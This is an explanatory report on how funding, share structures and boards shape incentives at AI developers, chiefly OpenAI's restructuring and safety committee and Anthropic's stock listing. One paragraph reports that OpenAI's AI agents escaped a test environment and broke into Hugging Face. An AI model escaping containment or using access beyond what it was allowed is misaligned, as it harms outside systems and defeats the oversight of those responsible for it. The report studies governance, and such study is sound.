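# How funding and corporate structure shape the incentives of AI safety research organisations

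## Who pays for AI safety work and who controls the organisations that do it

AI safety research is the study of how to stop artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure or the pursuit of aims its makers never intended. The work is expensive because its researchers could earn very high salaries elsewhere and many experiments need a lot of compute, the chips and data-centre time used to train, test and run AI models. Investors, customers, donors, governments and cloud companies all fund it, for different reasons and on different terms. A researcher who finds a product unsafe may work for the company that needs to sell it, or for a charity whose largest donor owns part of that company.

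The people who fund an AI safety organisation and the people who can remove its leaders are often different. How much financial and corporate ties affect what its staff study, publish and release depends on both groups.

### The organisations and their money

Much AI safety work happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They employ safety researchers alongside those who build and sell the products. Safety start-ups also raise money from investors, but with safety as their central promise. The best-known is Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. Third-party evaluators, such as the Californian nonprofit METR, test developers' models or examine their safety claims. Research nonprofits study the underlying problems, mostly with donors' money,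 and government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute test models and do research for the state. The categories overlap, since an evaluator can be a nonprofit and also do research.

What a payer can take back differs a good deal from one kind of money to another.

| Money | Who supplies it | What the payer gets | What the payer can withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares | Investors | Part ownership, often with votes | The next investment, but not the last one |
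| Convertible notes | Investors | A loan that turns into shares later | The loan itself, if it falls due before it converts |
| Sales | Customers and clients | A product, or a piece of testing | Future orders |
| Grants | Foundations and individual donors | Work on an agreed subject | Renewal, and sometimes unpaid instalments |
| Public budgets | Governments | Testing, research and advice | Next year's budget, or the institute's mandate |
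| Compute credits | Cloud companies and developers | Goodwill, future customers, useful findings | Unused credits, and access to the machines or models |

Share capital is the hardest form of funding to withdraw. An investor who regrets buying shares can sell them to someone else, but the company keeps the money. A nonprofit on a one-year grant has to go back to its funder within months. So a company with profit-seeking owners and years of money in the bank can be freer from funders' pressure, for a while, than a charity with a sympathetic donor. Convertible notes fall between shares and grants in this respect, and they can make a company's accounts misleading. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes a reported loss of about $80 billion, which Anthropic had not paid out in cash, to notes that it had to revalue as its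 share price rose.

### Who can overrule whom

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors usually choose their own successors, and state attorneys general oversee its charitable assets. A nonprofit can also control a for-profit company by appointing its directors, as the OpenAI Foundation does at OpenAI. Investors then supply the company's capital, but the nonprofit's directors, who have no duty to make money for those investors, choose its board.

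A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. It may or may not be controlled by a nonprofit. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under the law of Delaware, the state where most American start-ups incorporate.

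The duty is hard to enforce. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe outsiders no duty on account of the public purpose, so a person whom the company harms cannot sue them for neglecting it. Only shareholders can sue, and they must together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. In a company worth $100 billion, shareholders would therefore need a $2 billion holding while it is private and $2 million once it is listed. Even then, directors who were informed and disinterested win unless their decision was one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but its board chooses the objectives and standards. It need not share the report with anyone else unless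 its charter or bylaws require it.

Being a public benefit corporation perhaps makes little difference to everyday decisions. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, points out that directors of ordinary Delaware corporations can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly link it to long-run value, and that courts rarely second-guess them. The difference is clearest when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News. He said the offer was so high that the directors could hardly refuse it without breaching their duty to shareholders, whatever they thought of the buyer. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have had other considerations to weigh.

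More depends on the rights attached to a company's shares, which can be split between different holders. Economic rights are a claim on the company's profits and value, while voting rights are a say in electing directors and approving major changes. Fernhill, an invented public benefit corporation, is worth $100 billion. Outside investors hold 70% of the economic rights and staff hold 30%. The founders have one extra share that carries 51% of the votes at shareholders' meetings but no claim on profits. A trust, whose trustees own nothing in the company, holds another special share that carries only the right to elect three of the five directors.

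Suppose Fernhill's directors hold back a new model and the company loses a tenth of its value. The investors lose $7 billion, the staff lose $3 billion, and the trustees lose nothing. The investors cannot vote out the three directors the trust elected, and the founders outvote them on the other two seats. They could sue, but would probably lose. They can, however, refuse to invest when Fernhill next asks for $20 billion.

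Anthropic's arrangement in 2026 has the same elements. For example, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes non-voting shares held mainly by strategic partners. Such partners are often also the company's suppliers, customers or competitors.

Scholars disagree about how people like Fernhill's trustees will behave. Weiss expects them to do too little. They hold the formal power, but investors, cloud partners and founders hold the capital, computing power and know-how, and the trustees may also understand the technology less well than the founders they oversee. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) accept that danger but warn that unaccountable guardians may also do too much and wreck their own cause. Their example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors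 and could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the firm's Israeli licensee. Unilever, which still controlled finance and operations, responded in 2022 by giving the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. Fried and Reiter could find only three firms of this type, and Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

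A cap on profits is another way to weaken the financial motive, and OpenAI once used one. Weiss doubts that it works, because a cloud company that invests to win a customer for its chips doesn't mind a cap on its dividends. A shareholder whose gains are capped also has less reason to give up money today for a better future, including a safer one.

### Four routes from money to conduct

Money can influence an organisation's decisions through its need for funds to survive, its growth targets, its staff's personal wealth, and its access to compute or models. Knowing who formally controls the organisation isn't enough to tell how this happens.

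The most direct pressure on an organisation is the need to survive. A nonprofit that loses its main grant must lay off staff, and a start-up that cannot raise its next round closes. Weiss argues that even directors whose interests match society's perfectly may give way if the alternative is to let the company fail, because a failed company cannot protect anyone. The strength of this pressure depends on how much the company and its investors need each other. Investors have competed to fund companies in the AI boom, and Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), a law firm's note on financing terms, describes deals in which they accept narrower vetoes. For instance, they may be able to block a sale of the company only when the price would return less than an agreed multiple of their money.

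A company with plenty of cash can still be under pressure to grow. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion in October 2026, against roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, which are contracts to buy a stated amount of computing capacity over coming years. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). At that pace, the commitments equal about 25 years of sales. They make sense only if sales keep multiplying, which gives the managers who signed them a standing reason to release the next model on time. Evaluators and nonprofits can face milder pressure to grow when a funder expects more staff or more reports each year.

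AI companies pay much of their wages in shares, which creates financial pressure from inside the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits "superstakeholders". It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from shareholders but not from these people. Employees have great leverage because they can walk out together. By Fried and Reiter's count, 700 of OpenAI's 770 staff threatened to do so in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The same leverage could serve safety if staff who joined for the mission refused to work on a reckless release. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This does not entirely remove the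 financial motive, because the charities will receive more if the share price is high.

An evaluator can test an unreleased model only if its developer grants access, so even an evaluator that takes no money from the developer may worry that publishing embarrassing findings will jeopardise future access. Developers also depend on other companies. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) noted that one of Anthropic's compute suppliers was a direct rival, the xAI division of SpaceX, and that either side could end the contract on 90 days' notice. It estimated that an emergency move elsewhere would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

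### When a delay is worth its cost

A company faces these pressures together when it has a model ready to release and some reason to wait. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic tells investors its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. A calculation with invented figures illustrates what such a decision depends on.

Delaying the model for more safety work would cost the company $5 billion and remove a 1% risk of an accident that does $1 trillion of harm. The company would bear $50 billion of that harm and other people the remaining $950 billion. At a 1% risk, the delay would avoid an expected $0.5 billion of harm to the company and $9.5 billion to everyone else. The total, $10 billion, is twice the cost of the delay, but a company that counts only its own losses would release the model because waiting would cost it $5 billion and save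 it only $0.5 billion.

Now let *w* be the weight that the company gives to a dollar of other people's losses, where 0 means that it ignores them and 1 means that it counts them like its own. It delays only if

0.5 + 9.5*w* > 5,

which requires *w* to be above 4.5/9.5, or about 0.47. The company need not be saintly, but it has to count strangers' losses at nearly half the value of its own.

Governance affects how much weight a company's decision-makers give to outsiders' interests. A trust or nonprofit board can put people in charge who care more about outsiders and lose no money when the share price falls. Dispersed ownership can have the opposite effect. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* draws on the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argue that shareholders weigh harm to others only to the extent that they feel responsible for it. A shareholder with a millionth of the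 votes feels hardly any responsibility, so thousands of decent people can accept a takeover offer even if each of them would have rejected the bidder's plans when deciding alone.

The case for delay also depends on the company's reserves, contracts and rivals. If waiting cost the company $2 billion, a weight of 0.16 would be enough. At $12 billion the threshold is above 1, and delay is not worthwhile even for society as a whole. Cash reserves keep the cost down because the company can survive a lost quarter of sales. Compute commitments fall due whether or not the model is on sale, so they matter mainly because a lost quarter could then lead to default. Rivals take customers and may also release something equally dangerous. If half the risk remains because a competitor goes ahead, the required weight rises from 0.47 to exactly 1. Fried and Reiter make the same point about companies without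 mission guardians, which they say will rush to take up any profitable business that companies with guardians give up.

The model leaves out several factors. A reputation for care may win customers, so the company loses less by waiting, and outsiders also lose something when a useful product arrives late. Liability shifts some of the harm from the public to the company. If courts made the company bear $300 billion of the trillion, the threshold would drop to 0.29. Liability can also affect what boards must monitor. Gadinis (2026) explains in lecture slides that Delaware boards must monitor risks that are critical to the business, and that a verdict that a design is unreasonably dangerous turns product safety into such a risk. But a company cannot pay out more than it has, so liability is a weaker deterrent for the largest accidents.

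The biggest omission is disagreement about the probability. The required weight is only 0.12 at a risk of 3%, but it is above 5 at a risk of 0.1%, where even the most public-spirited board would release the model. Two directors who care equally about strangers can therefore vote differently because their estimates differ. People whose savings depend on the release also have a reason to find the lower estimate convincing, so money can sway the decision without making anyone care less about strangers.

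### Three grades of influence

Safety research can shift that estimate or make the danger easier to remove, but it matters only if it affects frontier practice, meaning what frontier developers do when they train, test, release or withhold a model. There are three levels of influence on frontier practice.

A safety finding can influence a developer at three levels. At the lowest, the developer cites the finding, perhaps in a system card, the report on capabilities, tests and risks that it publishes with a model. At the middle level, the developer tests for the problem, either on a single model or as a standing commitment in its safety framework, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it does if it finds them. At the highest, the developer changes training or release because of the finding. For example, suppose an outside team shows that models behave better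 when they can tell they are being tested. The developer could cite the team's paper in a footnote (lowest), run the team's test on its next model (middle), or retrain that model or delay its launch until it behaves as well when it can't tell it is being tested (highest).

The hardest part is showing that a developer made a change because of outsiders' work. The developer may have planned the change anyway, or may credit outsiders out of courtesy, so a claim to the highest grade needs a stated reason, a date or a before-and-after comparison. The grades also differ in cost to the developer. A citation is nearly free, a test takes some staff time and compute, and a postponed launch can cost billions. A long list of citations is therefore weak evidence that a developer would accept a delay.

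## OpenAI: from a charity to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and by 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, set up a Delaware nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. They defined AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI has since changed its structure twice, in 2019 and 2025, to raise more money. Each time, the nonprofit had to decide how much control and future profit to give up.

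### Why the charity took investors

Donations could not keep up with the cost of computing. Many of OpenAI's corporate rivals belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and so did not pay market rates for server time (Fortune, 2019). Musk had been the biggest early donor, but in early 2018 he reduced his commitment and left the board. OpenAI said that the growing interest in AI at Tesla, his car company, gave him a conflict of interest. As a nonprofit, OpenAI could not sell shares to make up the shortfall or offer recruits stock as a start-up can. When it announced its new structure in March 2019, it said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. *A nonprofit on top, billions below* (NBC News) reports that OpenAI expected to need "on the order of $10 billion".

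The new structure was OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership that the nonprofit controlled. Investors and employees could own stakes in it, but their returns were capped, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. If a stake bought for $10 million grew to $5 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit $4 billion, whereas an ordinary shareholder would keep all $5 billion. If the stake grew to $400 million, below the cap, the investor would keep all of it, just as an ordinary shareholder would.

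A cap that high does little to weaken the usual profit incentive, because the investor gains from every extra dollar until the investment has grown a hundredfold, which very few investments ever do. The cap mainly determines who gets the money if profits are enormous. Later investors negotiated lower caps with OpenAI deal by deal. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then a single-digit multiple, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a post on GreaterWrong. With a cap of six times, for example, $10 million returns at most $60 million, and a fast-growing company can reach that limit in a few years. Caps that low cost investors money, which probably helps explain why OpenAI later wanted to remove them.

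Investors in OpenAI LP had no vote on who ran it. The nonprofit's directors governed the partnership, chose their own successors and owed their duty to the mission. On paper, this seems about as strong as protection against investors could be.

### The board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman. They needed no investor's consent, and Microsoft, by then the largest investor, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

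Three days later Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team, and OpenAI's staff understood that Microsoft had jobs for all of them too. Nine in ten employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the buyers were unlikely to go ahead if most of the staff left. By 22 November Altman had his job back. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat on the new board, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became its chair.

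The directors still had the legal right to keep Altman out, and according to the staff's letter they had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have built much the same models for an ordinary company, and the nonprofit would have controlled very little. The threat depended on Microsoft's offer, because seven hundred researchers and engineers can't easily take their work elsewhere unless somebody has the compute ready for them.

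The episode is an imperfect test of whether money overrides safety. The directors never said they had dismissed Altman over a safety decision, and they explained the dismissal so badly that employees without shares might have rebelled too. Still, the people whom *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls superstakeholders overturned, within five days, a decision that investors had no formal way to challenge.

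### The plan to end nonprofit control

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts how news broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit board. That December, OpenAI published its plan for a public benefit corporation to run the business and for the nonprofit to become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. The main reason was again to raise money. Investors wanted ordinary shares, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made part of the money it promised in March 2025 conditional on a restructuring by the end of that year.

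Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, and Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, stood in the way of the plan. Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own financial adviser. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up the most contested part of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, and the caps would still go. OpenAI argued that the caps had made sense when it looked as though a single AGI project might dominate. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the retreat to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Outside groups had also campaigned against the plan, so the officials may not deserve all of the credit.

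On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, which exchanged old claims on the company for new ones. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27%, worth about $135 billion, and kept commercial rights to OpenAI's models. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so. Altman reportedly took no shares.

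Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) is one of the fullest comparisons of the old structure, the plan and the result. Its signatories are a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, all critics of the restructuring.

| | Capped-profit company, 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control of the company | The nonprofit's board | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | The Foundation appoints the directors and can block unsafe releases |
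| Whose interests come first | The mission | Directors weigh a public benefit against shareholders' interests | The mission alone in safety and security decisions, a balance elsewhere |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |

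The nonprofit probably did not get a fair price for the profits above the caps. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the old caps went up to only about $272 billion. If that is the total investors could have received, and we ignore the nonprofit's small ordinary stake, the nonprofit would have got nothing from the first $272 billion and everything after that. On a total payout of $1 trillion, it would have received $728 billion under the old arrangement, compared with $260 billion from a 26% stake under the new one. On a payout of only $200 billion, it would have received nothing under the old arrangement and $52 billion under the new one. The old arrangement is better for the nonprofit only if the total payout exceeds about $368 billion.

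The Foundation therefore traded most of the gains from extreme success for a substantial share of the gains from moderate success. This looks like a poor exchange, because OpenAI's shares already implied a value of $500 billion when the deal closed. But OpenAI has never published the caps, so the estimate could be far off.

The new stake may still give the Foundation better incentives than the old claim. A charity that gains only if the company becomes enormous has a reason to gamble, whereas an owner of ordinary shares also loses money if the company does moderately badly. The Foundation's right to extra shares partly offsets this improvement. It takes effect if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year on average, and Not For Private Gain warns that it could tempt the Foundation to favour speed over caution. Unlike the trustees of the hypothetical company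 Fernhill, who lost nothing when its value fell, the Foundation would lose $13 billion if delaying a model cut the value of a $500 billion OpenAI by a tenth. Its directors would not lose that money personally, but they would have less to give away.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting. California's are set out in a memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General (2025) and the nonprofit, and Delaware's are in a Statement of No Objection with largely the same terms.

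The most unusual term suspends the directors' usual balancing duty on safety and security issues. On these issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". For the invented model, a delay would cost the company $5 billion and avoid $10 billion of expected harm. Directors who followed this rule would ignore the $5 billion cost to shareholders, so the weight they gave to strangers would no longer have to reach 0.47 for them to choose a delay.

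A director acting in good faith can still get around the rule by counting lost revenue as a loss to the mission, if they believe that humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead. Taylor (2025), who chairs both boards, seems close to this view, writing in *Built to benefit everyone* that the new structure "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together". Someone who believes that will seldom notice a conflict between the two. OpenAI has also not said publicly which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions, and Not For Private Gain regrets that the duty does not explicitly cover lobbying.

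Because the duty is in the company's charter, the Foundation can enforce it by removing directors who ignore it. Shareholders with large enough holdings could in principle sue, but few are likely to want directors to disregard their interests. The attorneys general have authority over charities, so they would mostly act indirectly, by pursuing the Foundation's directors for tolerating a breach. California can also seek to enforce the memorandum itself in the Superior Court in San Francisco, though the nonprofit is party to it and the company is not.

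The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can demand safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, must not be a director of the company, but he may attend all of its board meetings and receives the information its directors receive. The committee's power is a stronger protection than the duty to consider only the mission, because the committee can act without persuading the company's directors.

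The committee's power comes from a contract in which the company grants it "an effective approval right" over safety and security matters. If the company released a model over the committee's objection, the Foundation could sue for breach of contract or dismiss the company's directors. If the committee itself approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons, it would be up to the attorneys general to act. California's attorney general is entitled to see the contract and any important amendment, but neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution listing the committee's powers is public.

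The Foundation appoints the company's directors through Class N shares, which only it holds, so it can enforce this right simply by voting. It can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate of incorporation that shareholders can do so too by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote for the removal, so Microsoft and the Foundation could block it together. That protection will weaken if OpenAI issues new shares and the Foundation's percentage falls.

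Perhaps a bigger weakness is that the Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares, and with them the Foundation's control. The memorandum expressly leaves that choice to the board, which consists almost entirely of people who are also directors of the company. When the deal closed, Kolter was the only exception. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least one more member of the Foundation's board served only there, a requirement that was up to the attorneys general to enforce. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI, as that member. California's text refers to a "current" nonprofit director, and Christiano was a new one, but even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment from October 2026, accepts that he satisfied the requirement.

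Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board as well, and OpenAI must train them every year to keep their two sets of duties separate. They seem unlikely to dismiss the company's board for neglecting the mission, since most of them are on it. The overlap matters less for the committee's power over releases, which the committee can use without a vote by the company's board, though its members must be willing to do so.

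Finally, the Foundation must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes. In California it must do so at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice requirement does not let the attorney general veto a change, but it gives him three weeks to examine it and, if necessary, go to court. He can hire experts to help review the change at the Foundation's expense.

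Neither the 21-day rule nor the right to charge the Foundation for experts covers the release of a model, however dangerous. The attorneys general would have to learn about a disputed release from the news or at their regular meetings with OpenAI, which are quarterly with the company's senior staff and twice a year with Foundation directors. No member of the public can enforce any of these terms. The nonprofit's beneficiaries are all of humanity, and under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents them.

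### A year under the new structure

OpenAI argues that the restructuring serves the mission by funding it. Before the deal closed, it said that the company would be able to raise the capital that frontier research requires and that the nonprofit's resources would grow along with the company. Taylor calls the result the industry's strongest form of mission-focused governance. He also says that talks with the attorneys general led to several changes and that OpenAI is better for them. The legal terms give his view some support, because OpenAI has a rule against considering shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions and an outside committee that can stop a release, and an ordinary Delaware public benefit corporation has neither.

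In November 2025 Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, called the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, but "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission because the nonprofit had lost its general control of the business and its claim to the largest profits. OpenAI has pledged that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. The group also objected that this pledge is not legally binding. OpenAI must keep publishing the charter that contains the pledge, but its certificate of incorporation does not include it.

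By the following September the dispute had moved from the documents to OpenAI's behaviour. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report from an opponent in the dispute, assessed 20 terms of the agreements. It judged OpenAI compliant on five and presumably compliant on eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It found no definite breaches but three potential ones, concerning the duty to consider only the mission, the resources that the company owes the nonprofit, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. It rated OpenAI partly compliant on protecting teenagers and left the other three terms open.

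The best evidence that the committee does something is the testimony its chair, Kolter, gave in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, had caused further delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. Sworn testimony about actual releases is stronger evidence than a promise in a charter, but Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and OpenAI has not disclosed when the committee intervened or why. The lack of resistance may mean that the committee has great authority, or that it has not yet asked for anything very expensive.

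Not For Private Gain mainly questions whether a few part-time directors can oversee a company of OpenAI's size. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help with this, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. At the same trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, whom the company can reasonably employ, but he left out the nonprofit's job of checking the company's work, which the attorneys general had fought to keep.

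This arrangement faced its most serious challenge so far in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that the company may have neglected its duty on safety. However, a mistaken judgement does not prove that anyone put shareholders first, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard of the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation. California's attorney general has opened his own, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

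The directors' business ties raise a more familiar conflict. The *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that Not For Private Gain describes as significant OpenAI customers. These ties don't mean that any of the directors is acting improperly, but the memorandum lets the company's board decide whether a relationship compromises a director's independence, so directors with such ties help make that decision.

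Christiano's appointment answers some of the critics' complaints, because he has the technical knowledge they wanted on the committee and does not sit on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He does not present his joining as an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and he asks the world to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. It is fair to judge the committee by the same standard, but it has so far published very little that would let outsiders do so.

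### Musk's lawsuit and the stock market listing

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, claiming that they had betrayed the charity he had helped to fund. He sought $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). A ruling in his favour might have settled how far a charity can go in turning itself into a business. But on 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury in California found unanimously that he had brought his two main claims too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding two days later.

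The jurors' form required them to stop there, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, so they never considered whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped. OpenAI won the case without a court approving its restructuring. Musk asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once, but when the commentary appeared, the judge had not granted it and Musk had not filed an appeal. His remaining claims are mostly about competition. The judge has expressed doubts about them, given how fiercely AI companies compete, and has appointed a mediator. Two of Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in a separate competition case in Texas, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI*.

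Ordinary shares opened the way to an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. OpenAI filed for one confidentially in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). By the end of that month it was reportedly considering a delay to 2027 because Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told staff in August that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In early November Brockman said that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

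A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create most new kinds of shares that can elect directors, and the attorneys general must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to give up its right to appoint directors. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm publicly that this right and the safety committee's contract will survive the IPO. Investors will probably press for clarity too, because the committee's power to stop a product launch affects the value of the shares.

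Listing would also make it easier to sue over the balancing duty. If the company were worth $500 billion, the stake shareholders need in order to sue would drop from $10 billion to $2 million. A campaign group with a rich donor could buy that many shares and sue to defend the mission, though the directors would probably still win.

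## Anthropic: a trust, founder control and a stock market listing

Anthropic's seven co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up the company, which makes the Claude models, the following year. It could sell shares from the start and never had a charity to convert. To keep investors from running it, the founders gave an outside trust the power to choose some of the directors. Then, with the stock market listing of November 2026, they gave themselves a majority of the shareholders' votes.

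### From early investors to Nasdaq

One of Anthropic's first funding rounds raised $124 million, according to an announcement listed in gwern.net's *'Anthropic' directory*. Another early investor was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Augment, a firm that deals in private companies' shares, writes in *Anthropic's S-1* that FTX's bankruptcy estate held roughly 8% of Anthropic and sold the stake to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million. Anthropic had nothing to repay when FTX failed, so FTX's creditors could recover money from the investment only by selling the shares.

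The cloud companies invested much larger sums. In May 2024, TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported that Anthropic had raised $7 billion over the past year, mostly from Amazon and Google. In 2025 Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and later $13 billion at $183 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*. It raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion before filing for a listing in June 2026 (Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*).

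Each of these three rounds diluted the existing owners by about 6 or 7%, although the largest raised nearly 19 times as much money as the smallest. Investors were paying for growth in revenue, which rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.58 billion in 2025, and then to $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026. A company growing this fast can largely set its own terms, which helps to explain why investors accepted the voting arrangements that came with the listing.

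Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that investors bought 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, a record for any listing, and that about $79.4 billion of that went to Anthropic.

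The other $2 billion or so went to existing shareholders. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven co-founders planned to sell about $260 million of stock, which would account for nearly all of it. Chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and other promised shares (Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*).

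### Why the accounts show a loss of $80.7 billion

The prospectus reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, about five times Anthropic's revenue. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Business Today attributes the loss mainly to the cost of data centres, but that can't be right because Anthropic spent only about $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in those six months.

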